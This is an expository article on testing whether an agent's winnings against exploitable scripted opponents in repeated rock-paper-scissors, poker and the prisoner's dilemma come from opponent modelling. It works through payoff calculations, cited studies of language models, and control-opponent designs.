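# Showing that an agent's gains against exploitable opponents come from modelling them

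## What is being claimed when an agent's winnings are credited to opponent modelling?

Opponent modelling means working out how another player chooses its moves and using the result to choose one's own. The term comes from chess and other competitive games. According to Albrecht and Stone's (2017) survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, researchers long designed game programs to guard against a perfect opponent, until they saw that real players have weaknesses and that a program with information about those weaknesses can do better than worst-case play.

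Researchers now test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in the same kind of contest, with many rounds of a simple game against a programmed opponent. They often credit a model's wins to opponent modelling. For example, *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares leading language models with people at repeated rock-paper-scissors, finds that the models win more often, and attributes the difference to "more sophisticated opponent models". This is a claim about what caused the wins, and quite different things can cause them.

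### The game

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Whatever one player gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. In the repeated version, the same two players meet for many rounds, and each can see the history, which is the record of both players' choices in every earlier round.

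In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) assembled 43 programs from competitions held around 2000. Matches last 1,000 rounds. The programs are scripted opponents, or bots, each with a known rule for choosing its moves. Some rules are elaborate, but others are as simple as always playing rock or playing whatever beats the opponent's previous move. One bot plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% of the time each.

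A close relative of that last program makes a convenient example. It plays rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%, drawing afresh each round and ignoring the history. Call it the rock bot, and call the player whose results need explaining the focal agent. If *r*, *p* and *s* are the bot's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, the focal agent's average payoff per round is:

- for paper, *r* − *s* = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4
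- for rock, *s* − *p* = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0
- for scissors, *p* − *r* = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against this particular opponent.

The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with probability one third. Its average payoff is a third of the sum of the three expressions above, which is zero for any *r*, *p* and *s*. An equilibrium player therefore breaks even in the long run against every opponent, including the rock bot, whatever mistakes the opponent makes. The rock bot is an exploitable opponent because some strategy earns more against it than equilibrium play guarantees. The excess is called the exploitation gain, and for paper it is 0.4 a round.

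The baseline, which is the average score from random play, depends on the payoffs. *Discovering Differences* used +3 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, so a player choosing at random averages about 0.67 a round against any opponent. A positive score under these rules is uninformative until one subtracts that average.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose one agent plays paper in every round, perhaps because its training left it with a habit of naming that move against any opponent. A second agent keeps a tally of the bot's moves, treats the tally as a forecast and plays the best response to it. Game theorists call this procedure fictitious play, and it dates from 1951. Once the tally has settled, the second agent also plays paper in every round, so both agents earn 0.4.

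If anything, the agent without an opponent model scores higher. If the second agent plays at random for the first ten rounds while it builds its tally, it can expect 36 points over 100 rounds, against 40 for the agent with the habit.

A longer match makes it more certain that a gain is real, but does not show where the gain came from. Over 100 rounds, an equilibrium player's total has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 8 points, so a score of 40 is about five standard deviations above average, and luck is already a poor explanation. Always playing paper is generic play, meaning play that does not depend on which opponent the agent faces, and it happens to be the best possible play against the rock bot. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, likewise conclude from a hide-and-seek game that "live payoff alone does not establish belief inference".

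### Four claims, and what can support them

"The agent won by modelling its opponent" can mean at least four things. They run here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | What it means against the rock bot | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff is high | The agent averages 0.4 a round, where equilibrium play guarantees 0 | The score, over enough rounds to rule out luck |
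| The play depends on evidence about this opponent | The agent plays paper because of what the bot has done, and would play differently against a different bot | Control opponents, false or missing histories, a change of opponent during the match |
| The agent can forecast the opponent | Its stated probabilities for the bot's next move come close to 60/20/20 | Forecasts scored against the bot's known rule |
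| A representation of the opponent causes the moves | Something inside the agent carries the bot's bias, and changing it changes the move | Finding that information in the model's hidden states (its internal activity) and altering it there |

Xie and colleagues arrange most of this as a chain in which the history leads to a forecast, the forecast to a best response, the best response to a move, and the move to a payoff. They use the chain to organise tests and do not assume that a language model follows these steps. They also hold that none of their measures alone identifies the model's internal algorithm.

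An agent can forecast its opponent poorly and still earn the best possible payoff, because many forecasts lead to the same move. In the two-move game of Xie and colleagues, every forecast on the same side of 50% has the same best response. In rock-paper-scissors, comparing the three payoffs shows that paper is the best response whenever the forecast gives rock at least a third and scissors at most a third. An agent that expected the rock bot to play paper 60% of the time and rock 40% would be wrong about the bot's most common move, but it would still choose paper and earn 0.4.

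Some older open models showed the opposite failure. They could predict a bot that repeats one move, yet they spread their own moves almost evenly. Accurate forecasting therefore does not show that an agent used the forecast to choose its moves.

An agent can also be sensitive to the history without having information about its opponent. A reactive rule is a fixed rule that chooses the next move from the last move or result. One such rule, beating the opponent's previous move, earns 0.16 a round against the rock bot. Falsifying the last entry in the history changes the agent's next move, even though the agent applies the same rule to every opponent. A test of dependence has to show that the way the agent responds to the history changes with the opponent.

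An experimenter can also tell the agent what the opponent believes or how it chooses, and see whether the agent then plays better. This tests whether the agent can use such information, not whether it can infer it from the history. Another method is to fit rival rules to the recorded moves and see which rule predicts them best. *Discovering Differences* bases its claims about opponent models on this kind of fitting, which is stronger evidence than a score. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also use it in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. They had GPT-5 agents play rock-paper-scissors against three algorithms of increasing sophistication, 40 rounds each, and the agents did better than human players. Their candidate explanations included a learner that tracks only which moves have been rewarded, with no representation of an opponent. A good fit supports the second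 claim and makes the fourth more plausible, but it cannot settle the fourth because, as Sohail and colleagues note, identical choices need not come from the same process.

### Does an opponent model have to be explicit?

Part of the disagreement over such results is about what "modelling" means. Researchers have mostly argued about this using the term "theory of mind", psychologists' name for the ability to infer what others believe and want.

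One camp requires the agent to have a full model of other minds. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) define theory of mind as a coherent, abstract and consistent causal account of how mental states produce behaviour, so social success without such an account does not count. They gave GPT-4o two logically equivalent problems, one about a man choosing between a nearby box and a distant basket of fruit, the other about a filmgoer choosing between an early and a late screening. Within each problem, its predictions looked much like a person's. Across the two, they correlated at only 0.48, although a single underlying theory should have produced matching answers. The tests date from November 2024 and GPT-4o is no longer current, so the figure is no guide to today's systems, but the standard does not depend on the model's age.

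Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, lean towards a similar view. They think evaluation should test whether a model matches the computation behind people's answers, not just the answers. Their example is a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. It passes the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising anything. The agent that always plays paper is similar, because it can win without modelling its opponent.

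The other camp cares about what the agent achieves. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish "literal" theory of mind, which is predicting others, from "functional" theory of mind, which is adapting to them. They argue that adapting does not necessarily require an explicit model. A definition that required one would make sense only if agents with models could behave in ways that agents without them could not, but according to reinforcement-learning theory, both have the same range of behaviour. They measure success by regret, which is how much less the agent earned than a best response would have.

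When that measure is applied to one opponent at a time, the agent that always plays paper has zero regret against the rock bot. Riemer and colleagues address this problem by drawing opponents from a varied set. They rate a task by the regret an agent incurs when it faces one opponent but plays the best response to another. For bots that each repeat a single move, this regret is 1.0 a round. The functional view is therefore defensible only if the opponents are varied enough that no single habit beats them all.

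The line between having a model and not having one is also less sharp than either camp suggests. Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function from the interaction history to a prediction about that agent. They distinguish these explicit models from implicit ones, where information about the opponent is contained in some other structure. For example, if the learner that tracks only its own payoffs samples all three moves often enough against the rock bot, it will value paper at 0.4, rock at 0 and scissors at −0.4. Since *r*, *p* and *s* must add up to 1, one can recover the bot's entire rule, 60/20/20, from those values, even though the learner has never predicted anything. If an agent retained only "paper is best", one could infer only that the bot plays rock at least a third of the time and scissors at most a third.

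Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this kind of observation into a theorem. It concerns environments, but a bot with a fixed rule can count as part of one. Their method is to offer the agent pairs of goals and watch which it pursues. With the rock bot, the choice might be between "rock comes up at most *k* times in the next 100 rounds" and "rock comes up more than *k* times". A competent agent switches from one to the other when *k* is near 60, and the switching point gives the bot away. In general, for an agent that handles goals of up to *n* successive steps and falls short of the best achievable success rate by at most a fraction *δ*, one can recover any transition probability *P* from its choices with an error no larger than

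√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For *P* = 0.6, *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, that is about 0.07. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and that see only part of their surroundings, provided *δ* is below one half. Both extensions matter in games where good players randomise their moves and the opponent's rule is hidden.

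This counts against the idea that a broadly capable agent could do without a model, but it doesn't show that an agent that wins has modelled its opponent. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with immediate outcomes need not have learned how its environment behaves, and winning the next round against the rock bot is much the same kind of short-range aim. They add that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. They also criticise an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, because the "model" it guarantees could be a constant function, the same action in every situation. By that standard, always playing paper would count as a model of the rock bot.

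A workable definition has to exclude that case without requiring a particular architecture. One option is to define an opponent model as information about how this particular opponent chooses its moves, drawn from evidence about it and used in choosing one's own. The tally-keeper and the learner that tracks payoffs both qualify. The habitual paper player doesn't, because it drew on no evidence, and neither does an agent that forecasts well but doesn't use its forecasts.

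### What happens with the next opponent

The distinction matters for predicting how an agent will do against other opponents. Against the bot from the competition set that favours scissors, the agent with the paper habit loses 0.4 a round for the whole match. The tally-keeper loses at first, then switches to rock and is soon earning 0.4 a round again. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their records against the rock bot alone. Lanctot and colleagues found that always playing paper loses an average of 613.5 points per 1,000-round match across their whole set of bots, while random play breaks even.

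Trained language models show the same pattern. Xie and colleagues tested one trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and reward. In matches of 50 rounds, where it could win at most 50 points, it averaged 38.3 as seeker and 33.4 as hider against a bot that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one. Against GPT-5.4 it averaged −8.6 as seeker and −17.5 as hider. Anyone who took its scores against the bot as evidence of a general skill at reading opponents would have wrongly expected positive scores against GPT-5.4 too.

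Whether the model is explicit also matters when the payoffs change but the opponent does not. Suppose a win with paper now scores 0. Paper then averages −0.2 against the rock bot, and rock, which averages 0, becomes the best response. An agent with a forecast of 60/20/20 can work this out before the next round. The learner that has only each move's past payoffs will keep playing paper until it has lost enough to switch.

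## How much can an agent win without modelling the opponent it faces?

An agent can beat a weak opponent without modelling it if generic play is enough to win. How much generic play can win depends on the game and the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play only breaks even on average, whoever the opponent is. In poker, it can win a great deal from weak opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who ignores the opponent's moves can sometimes get the largest payoff in the game.

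### Equilibrium play and gifts

A poker player can win by large margins without adjusting to its opponents. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to the equilibrium strategy and does not model its opponents. It beat all of them. The best, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 per 100. A simple bot that staked all its chips on every hand lost 381 per 100. GTO Wizard AI won by that margin without adjusting to the bot's habit, although someone who saw only the score might think it had.

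Provost and colleagues explain such results by distinguishing two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is a move that an equilibrium player would never make and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is making a move from the equilibrium strategy too often or too rarely. Equilibrium play automatically profits from expected-value mistakes but earns nothing from frequency mistakes.

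The only mistakes in rock-paper-scissors are frequency mistakes, which means playing some moves too often and others too rarely. Every move earns 0 on average against an opponent who mixes the three equally, so the rock bot loses nothing by overplaying rock until an opponent plays more paper. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) note in *Best of Both Worlds* that in any symmetric zero-sum game whose equilibrium strategy uses every available move, a player who sticks to that strategy wins nothing on average, however badly the opponent plays.

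Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, gave the name "gifts" to the strategies that equilibrium play does profit from. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, restate the definition, under which an opponent's strategy is a gift if it does worse than a best response would against at least one equilibrium strategy.

In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, a player can profit from an opponent's mistakes without modelling the opponent. *Mistakes in Games* (Ganzfried, 2019) adds a fourth move, Q, which ties with rock and scissors and loses to paper when the second player chooses it. Mixing rock, paper and scissors equally is still an equilibrium strategy for the first player, and it now earns an average of (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or one third of a point, whenever the second player chooses Q. A bot that chose Q in 60% of rounds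 would lose an average of 0.2 points a round to this strategy, which ignores the history of play.

Ganzfried also describes Kuhn poker, a three-card game small enough to compare what an agent gains from a gift with what it gains from knowing the opponent. Each player puts in $1 and receives one card from a King, a Queen and a Jack. The first player can bet another $1 or check. The second player can call or fold after a bet, and can bet after a check. Calling with a Jack always loses an extra dollar, because a Jack cannot win.

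Suppose the second player calls every bet with a Jack and otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. Equilibrium play guarantees the first player an average of −1/18 of a dollar a hand, since acting first is a disadvantage. One of the first player's equilibrium strategies bets every King. The first player holds the King and the second the Jack in one hand out of six, and the bad call then wins the first player an extra dollar, so this strategy earns −1/18 + 1/6 = 1/9. The best response also bets every Queen, because the second player will call with the Jack, and earns 2/9, which is 5/18 of a dollar more than the guarantee. The equilibrium strategy gets three fifths of that gain without any information about the opponent, and only the remaining 1/9 of a dollar depends on knowing about the calls.

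Even cruder generic play can do well. Ganzfried reports a Kuhn poker tournament among six programs, one of which chose at random except that it avoided obviously bad moves, such as calling with a Jack or folding a King. It lost to the equilibrium players but had a positive score overall.

An agent can therefore show a positive exploitation gain in poker while playing every opponent the same way. The fair baseline is what an equilibrium player earns from the same bot. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes a comparison of this kind. Deviation-Based Best Response, an algorithm, at first plays near-equilibrium poker while it counts the opponent's actions, then switches to a best response to those counts. Against weak programs, it earned significantly more over the whole match than near-equilibrium play did, and the difference is the gain from using the counts.

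Gifts also matter to a cautious player. Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms keep a running total of the gifts received, and one of them leaves equilibrium play only when it could lose no more than that total. In rock-paper-scissors the total stays at zero, so nobody can profit from the rock bot without taking a risk. A sustained profit at rock-paper-scissors at least rules out equilibrium play as the explanation.

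### Always defecting

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. The game is not zero-sum, and the usual scripted opponents are an unconditional cooperator, which cooperates whatever happens, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, the focal agent's totals are:

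| Focal agent's strategy | Against the unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 14 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 32 |

Always defecting earns 5 in every round against the unconditional cooperator, and no strategy can do better. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate.

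The perfect score of 50 is very weak evidence of modelling. In any single round, defecting pays more than cooperating whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). An agent that reasons one round at a time will therefore always defect without consulting the history, which happens to be the best strategy against the one opponent that never retaliates. Constant defection does poorly against tit-for-tat, but counting wins instead of points hides this, because the defector still finishes ahead by 14 to 9.

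The wording of a prompt can lead language models to always defect. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and three other models what they would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. With neutral wording, the models mostly cooperated after mutual cooperation. When the researchers added the sentence "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five switched to always defecting, though GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 did so less consistently in the opening round. Against the unconditional cooperator, this switch would raise an agent's total from 30 to 50 points, even though the instruction contains no information about how the opponent plays.

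Pal and colleagues also ran ten-round games in which the models knew which round was the last. Only GPT-5 defected at the end. They call the other models' failure to do so remarkable because defecting in the last round is best whatever a player believes about its opponent. GPT-5's defection is therefore evidence that it understood the payoffs, but not that it had worked out whom it was playing.

### Habits that suit the bot

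In rock-paper-scissors a habit does not have to be extreme to pay. Against the rock bot, paper earns 0.4, rock 0 and scissors −0.4, so an agent that ignores the history earns

0.4 × (its share of paper − its share of scissors).

An agent that plays paper half the time, rock 30% of the time and scissors 20% wins 0.12 a round on average. Any agent that mildly prefers paper to scissors will look as if it has found the bot's weakness, and one that mildly prefers scissors will look as if it hasn't.

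If the bot's favourite move is picked at random, a player who always makes the same move has a one in three chance of having picked the best response. Selection raises those odds, because a developer who tries several prompts against a bot that favours rock and keeps the most successful one may end up with an agent that favours paper against any opponent. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, observe that people commonly choose strategies this way in game-playing AI. The developer has then used evidence about the opponent, but the agent starts the match with a fixed habit.

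### Beating the last move

A reactive rule can do something that a habit can't, which is to profit from the rock bot and from its opposites as well. Take the rule of playing whatever beats the opponent's previous move. The rock bot's previous move was rock 60% of the time, and the agent then plays paper, which earns 0.4. After paper (20%) it plays scissors and earns −0.4, and after scissors (20%) it plays rock and earns 0. The average is

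0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

The same calculation for a bot with any fixed probabilities *r*, *p* and *s* gives

*r*(*r* − *s*) + *p*(*p* − *r*) + *s*(*s* − *p*) = ½[(*r* − *p*)² + (*p* − *s*)² + (*s* − *r*)²].

Relabelling the moves leaves this expression unchanged, so the rule also earns 0.16 against a paper bot (20% rock, 60% paper, 20% scissors) and a scissors bot (20/20/60). Since squares are never negative, the rule profits on average against every bot that draws its moves independently from fixed probabilities that are not all equal.

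This rule is harder to distinguish from modelling than a habit is, because its output looks like adaptation. The agent plays mostly paper against the rock bot, scissors against the paper bot and rock against the scissors bot, in each case 60% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds it gains about 160 points from each bot, with a standard deviation of about 29, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Yet the agent remembers only one move and applies the same rule to every opponent. In these matches, the clearest sign that it isn't modelling them is that it gains only 40% of what a best response earns. A control bot that cycles from rock to scissors to paper exposes the rule more directly, because it beats the agent in every round after the first.

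### Repeating what has paid

An agent can also reach the best response by reward learning, which means trying the moves and repeating the ones that have scored well. It doesn't need to predict the opponent's next move. Suppose it starts a 100-round match against the rock bot by trying each of the three moves ten times. Its expected score over those 30 rounds is zero. If it then settles on paper, its expected score over the remaining 70 rounds is 28 points.

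Riemer and colleagues used a learner of this type as a baseline. It keeps a table of how well each move has scored, given what both players did in the previous round, and the entries start high so that it tries every move. Over 100 rounds against bots that repeat a single move, it fell short of a perfect score by 0.083 a round, or about 8 points in total. The open language models in the same test, all from 2023, fell short by 0.54 to 1.02 a round, compared with 1 for random play. Those models are outdated, and Sohail and colleagues' GPT-5 agents have since outscored people, but the baseline still shows that a program can score almost perfectly against a simple bot without predicting its moves.

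Reward learning also has mathematical guarantees. Müller and colleagues built an algorithm that learns only from its own payoffs, without using the opponent's moves. It starts with almost all its weight on the equilibrium strategy and a little on a reward learner. Whenever the payoffs suggest that another strategy would earn more than equilibrium play, the algorithm doubles the learner's weight and restarts it. In rock-paper-scissors, its expected total loss stays below a fixed constant, however long the match and whatever the opponent does. Against an opponent like the rock bot, its winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds *T*, and the gap between them and the best response's total grows only about as fast as √*T*.

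A reward learner has an implicit opponent model, so reward learning is a rival explanation only for the stronger claims that an agent forecasts its opponent's moves or has worked out the rule behind them. Changing the opponent during a match can distinguish a reward learner from a forecaster. Comparing scores across different bots won't, because both kinds of agent end up with a different response to each bot.

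Reward learners also have an unusually easy time against scripted bots, because past payoffs are a good guide only while the opponent stays the same, and a bot with fixed probabilities never changes. Lyu and Xu illustrate the problem with two opponents. Against the first, a strategy wins with the same high probability in every game. Against the second, it wins with that probability for *n* games, after which the opponent repairs the weakness. The first *n* results follow the same distribution in both cases, so the player cannot tell from them whether the strategy is still likely to win the next game.

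### What it is worth to tell opponents apart

Using several bots instead of one makes it harder for a habit to succeed, but a strategy may still suit the whole pool on average. To measure how much the pool leaves for opponent modelling to add, let *U*(*s*, *j*) be the average payoff of strategy *s* against opponent *j*, and let *E*<sub>*j*</sub> be the average over the opponents in the pool. The value of knowing the opponent is

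*E*<sub>*j*</sub>[max<sub>*s*</sub> *U*(*s*, *j*)] − max<sub>*s*</sub> *E*<sub>*j*</sub>[*U*(*s*, *j*)].

The first term is what a player earns if it is told who its opponent is before each match and plays the best response. The second is what it earns if it must use one strategy against the whole pool and picks the best one.

In a pool where two thirds of the bots are rock bots and one third are paper bots, an informed player uses paper against the rock bots and scissors against the paper bots, and earns 0.4 a round against both. A player who always chooses paper earns 0.4 against the rock bots and 0 against the paper bots, an average of 0.267. Always playing rock or always playing scissors averages −0.133. Knowing the opponent is therefore worth 0.4 − 0.267 = 0.133 a round. A player who cannot tell the bots apart can still earn two thirds of what the informed player earns.

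| Strategy | Rock bot | Paper bot | Scissors bot | Pool of two-thirds rock bots, one-third paper bots | Equal pool of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.267 | 0 |
| Beat the last move | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Best response to each bot | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the uneven pool, no rule that looks only at the previous round can average more than 0.267. If the opponent has just played paper, the chance that it is a paper bot rises from 33% to 60%, but paper is still the better choice, earning 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, whereas scissors earns 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. After two papers in a row, the chance is 82% and scissors becomes the better move. An agent that averages clearly more than 0.267 over many matches must therefore have combined evidence from more than one round, as both a tally-keeper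 and a reward learner do.

In the equal pool, every habit averages 0 and the value of knowing the opponent is the full 0.4. The score to beat there is the reactive rule's 0.16.

The formula's value depends on which strategies the second maximum ranges over. When the bots ignore the history, it is natural to include only single moves and fixed mixtures of moves. If rules that learn during the match are also included, the second term already contains the benefit of modelling, and the difference measures only the payoff lost while finding out which opponent the agent faces.

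The prisoner's dilemma shows how a player can lose points by having to find out which opponent it faces. Suppose half the opponents are unconditional cooperators and half play tit-for-tat. A player who knows which is which averages (50 + 32)/2 = 41 points over ten rounds. A player who does not know can defect in the first two rounds and see whether the opponent still cooperates in the second. If it does, the player keeps defecting and earns 50. Otherwise the player cooperates until the last round, defects then, and earns 29. The average is 39.5, a loss of 1.5 points. In short matches, this loss can be a large share of the possible gain. According to *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), Hoehn and colleagues measured it for short matches against unknown opponents in 2005.

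### Does the task demand adaptation?

Riemer and colleagues rate a task with a regret measure that can also serve as a related test. It is the average regret per round from playing the best response to one partner against a second, with both partners drawn independently from the pool.

When each bot repeats one move and the three kinds are equally common, the average regret is 1.0 a round. If the first partner always plays rock, the prepared response is paper. If the second partner also plays rock, paper wins and the regret is 0. If the second plays paper, the round is a tie where scissors would have won, so the regret is 1. If the second plays scissors, paper loses where rock would have won, so the regret is 2. Each case has probability one third, so the average is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.0. By symmetry, the average is the same whichever move the first partner repeats.

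With the 60/20/20 bots in equal numbers, the three regrets are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the average falls to 0.4. In the even mix of unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players, the best response to one type scores 18 points below the best possible over ten rounds against the other. The player meets that other type half the time, so the expected regret is 0.9 a round.

Cross-partner regret can overstate how much a task requires an agent to tell its opponents apart. In the pool of two-thirds rock bots and one-third paper bots, a player prepared for a rock bot meets a paper bot with probability 2/9 and loses 0.4 as a result. A player prepared for a paper bot meets a rock bot with the same probability and loses 0.8. The expected regret is 2/9 × (0.4 + 0.8) = 0.267, twice the value of knowing the opponent. The two measures differ because Riemer and colleagues' player has prepared for a randomly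 drawn partner and so sometimes plays scissors, a poor choice for this pool, while the value of knowing the opponent assumes a player who uses the best single strategy for the whole pool.

The regret measure is always at least as large as the other, because preparing for a random partner ignores the actual opponent and so cannot earn more than the best single strategy. It also needs a rule for ties. If the pool contains a bot that plays at random, every move is a best response to it, and the expected regret depends on which move the experimenter selects.

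## What do unexploitable and differently biased control opponents show?

An experimenter can test whether an agent's play depends on its opponent by changing only the opponent. An unexploitable opponent shows how the agent plays when there is no weakness to exploit, while a set of opponents with different weaknesses shows whether the agent finds each opponent's weakness.

### A bot that plays at random

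Against a bot that chooses each move with probability one third, every strategy averages 0. A reliably positive score therefore points to a fault in the experiment. The prompt may reveal the bot's move before the agent chooses, the bot's random number generator may be predictable, or the scoring may be wrong.

An agent can exploit a random opponent if it can predict the opponent's generator. In the first programming competition for the game, Billings (1999) let entrants write their own generators but required a fixed seed so that he could reproduce the results. One entry, Nostradamus, reverse-engineered the standard generator and used it to beat the random player. Fixed sequences that look random have the same problem. One of the 43 bots that Lanctot and colleagues assembled takes its moves from the digits of pi, and an agent that recognised the digits could win every round.

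In a 1,000-round match against a random bot, luck alone produces totals with a standard deviation of about 26 points. Lanctot and colleagues had Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model, play ten such matches, and it averaged −3.7 points per match. The standard error of that average is about 8 points, so the result is consistent with the average of zero expected from a sound experiment.

Small leaks are hard to find this way. If the agent sees the bot's move in advance in one round out of twenty, it gains 0.05 a round, and an experimenter needs about 2,100 rounds for an 80% chance of noticing. Some scoring errors never show up. If the code swaps rock's wins and losses, rock still averages 0 against a random bot.

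Making many comparisons can also produce false alarms. Lanctot and colleagues report that their most successful bot beat a random player by 9.31 points a match. They attribute this to deterministic generators and to taking the maximum of noisy averages. Noise could account for most of the margin. If each average covers 50 matches, its standard error is 3.7, and the largest of 43 such averages is typically about 8 from noise alone.

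Every agent has the same expected payoff here, so the useful measurement is how often the agent plays each move. Suppose it plays paper 45% of the time, rock 35% and scissors 20%. With the same habit, it would earn 0.4 × (0.45 − 0.20) = 0.10 a round against the rock bot. If it actually earns 0.30 there, the habit accounts for about a third of its winnings.

It is best to pool the moves from many matches, because an agent that models its opponents can look habitual in a single match. Suppose an agent counts its opponent's moves and counters the most frequent one. Against a random bot, one move can lead the count by chance for a long time, so the agent keeps playing the same counter. Over many matches it favours each move about equally often, while a habitual player favours the same move in every match.

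An experimenter who can see a model's output probabilities can measure its distribution of moves without counting them. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) adds up the probability of all the tokens that name each move, and uses the probability of the likeliest move as a measure of how deterministic the model is. Aligned models, which developers have trained further to make them better assistants, did worse than base models against an adversary that knew these probabilities. But this measure describes one round at a time, so it can't distinguish a tally-keeper from a player who always chooses paper, since both are certain of their move in almost every round. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to average the probabilities over many different histories.

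### What exploitation costs against an equilibrium player

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays paper against a random bot loses nothing on average. But in poker, strategies that exploit one opponent often lose money to an equilibrium player, so matches against an equilibrium player also show how much exploitative play loses when there is nothing to exploit.

Against the Kuhn poker opponent who calls every bet with a Jack, betting every Queen raises the first player's average from 1/9 to 2/9 of a dollar a hand. An equilibrium opponent folds the Jack and calls with the King, so betting the Queen wins $1 half the time and loses $2 the other half, for an average of −1/2. Checking the Queen averages −1/3. The bet therefore costs 1/6 of a dollar whenever the first player holds the Queen, or 1/18 a hand. An agent that bets its Queens against both opponents takes this loss against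 the equilibrium opponent, while an agent that has worked out which opponent it is facing avoids it by betting them only against the caller.

A loss to an equilibrium player may also come from playing badly in general. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, write programs for Leduc hold'em. This is a small poker game with six cards (two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings), two betting rounds and one shared card. The average winnings per 100-hand match were:

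| Player | Against equilibrium play | Against a bot that always calls | Against a bot that always folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0.0 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved by evolutionary search | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 |
| Neural network trained by reinforcement learning | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 |

The programs lost 4.4 points to the equilibrium player. They won 48 more points from the caller than equilibrium play did, but 15 fewer from the folder. The network lost heavily to the equilibrium player and won less from both weak bots than equilibrium play did, so its positive scores against those bots are not evidence that it exploited them.

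### Crossing three mirrored bots

Generic play can still profit from one bot by chance. To rule this out, the experimenter can test the agent on the rock bot and its two mirror images, the paper bot and the scissors bot. The agent plays each of them from an empty history. The experimenter then works out what the response it learned against each bot would earn against all three. This is a crossed design. For an agent that finds the best response every time, the payoffs per round are:

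| Response learned against | Against the rock bot | Against the paper bot | Against the scissors bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock bot (paper) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Paper bot (scissors) | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Scissors bot (rock) | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The diagonal cells, where each response is played against the bot it came from, average 0.4. The other six cells average −0.2. The contrast is the first average minus the second, or 0.6.

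An agent with a fixed habit has a contrast of zero. One that always plays paper has the same three numbers in every row (0.4, 0 and −0.4), so the diagonal and the rest of the table both average 0. The same holds for any generic strategy and any set of bots. If the agent earns *u*<sub>*j*</sub> from bot *j* regardless of which bot it met before, then with *n* bots each *u*<sub>*j*</sub> appears once on the diagonal and *n* − 1 times off it, so the two averages are equal. The gifts that equilibrium play collects in poker cancel in the same way.

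No extra matches are needed, because the bots ignore the history. Researchers can record the agent's moves in, say, the last 20 rounds against each bot, then use the bots' known probabilities to calculate the average score those moves would get against each bot. This also removes the effect of luck in the bots' draws.

A reactive rule still passes this test. An agent that always plays the move that beats its opponent's previous move earns 0.16 against each of the three bots, so the diagonal averages 0.16. The mix of moves it produces against the rock bot would earn 0 against the paper bot and −0.16 against the scissors bot. By symmetry, the off-diagonal cells average −0.08, so the contrast is 0.24. An agent that correctly infers the best response but plays it in only 40% of rounds, and plays at random in the rest, also gets 0.24, so the size of the contrast doesn't distinguish the two agents.

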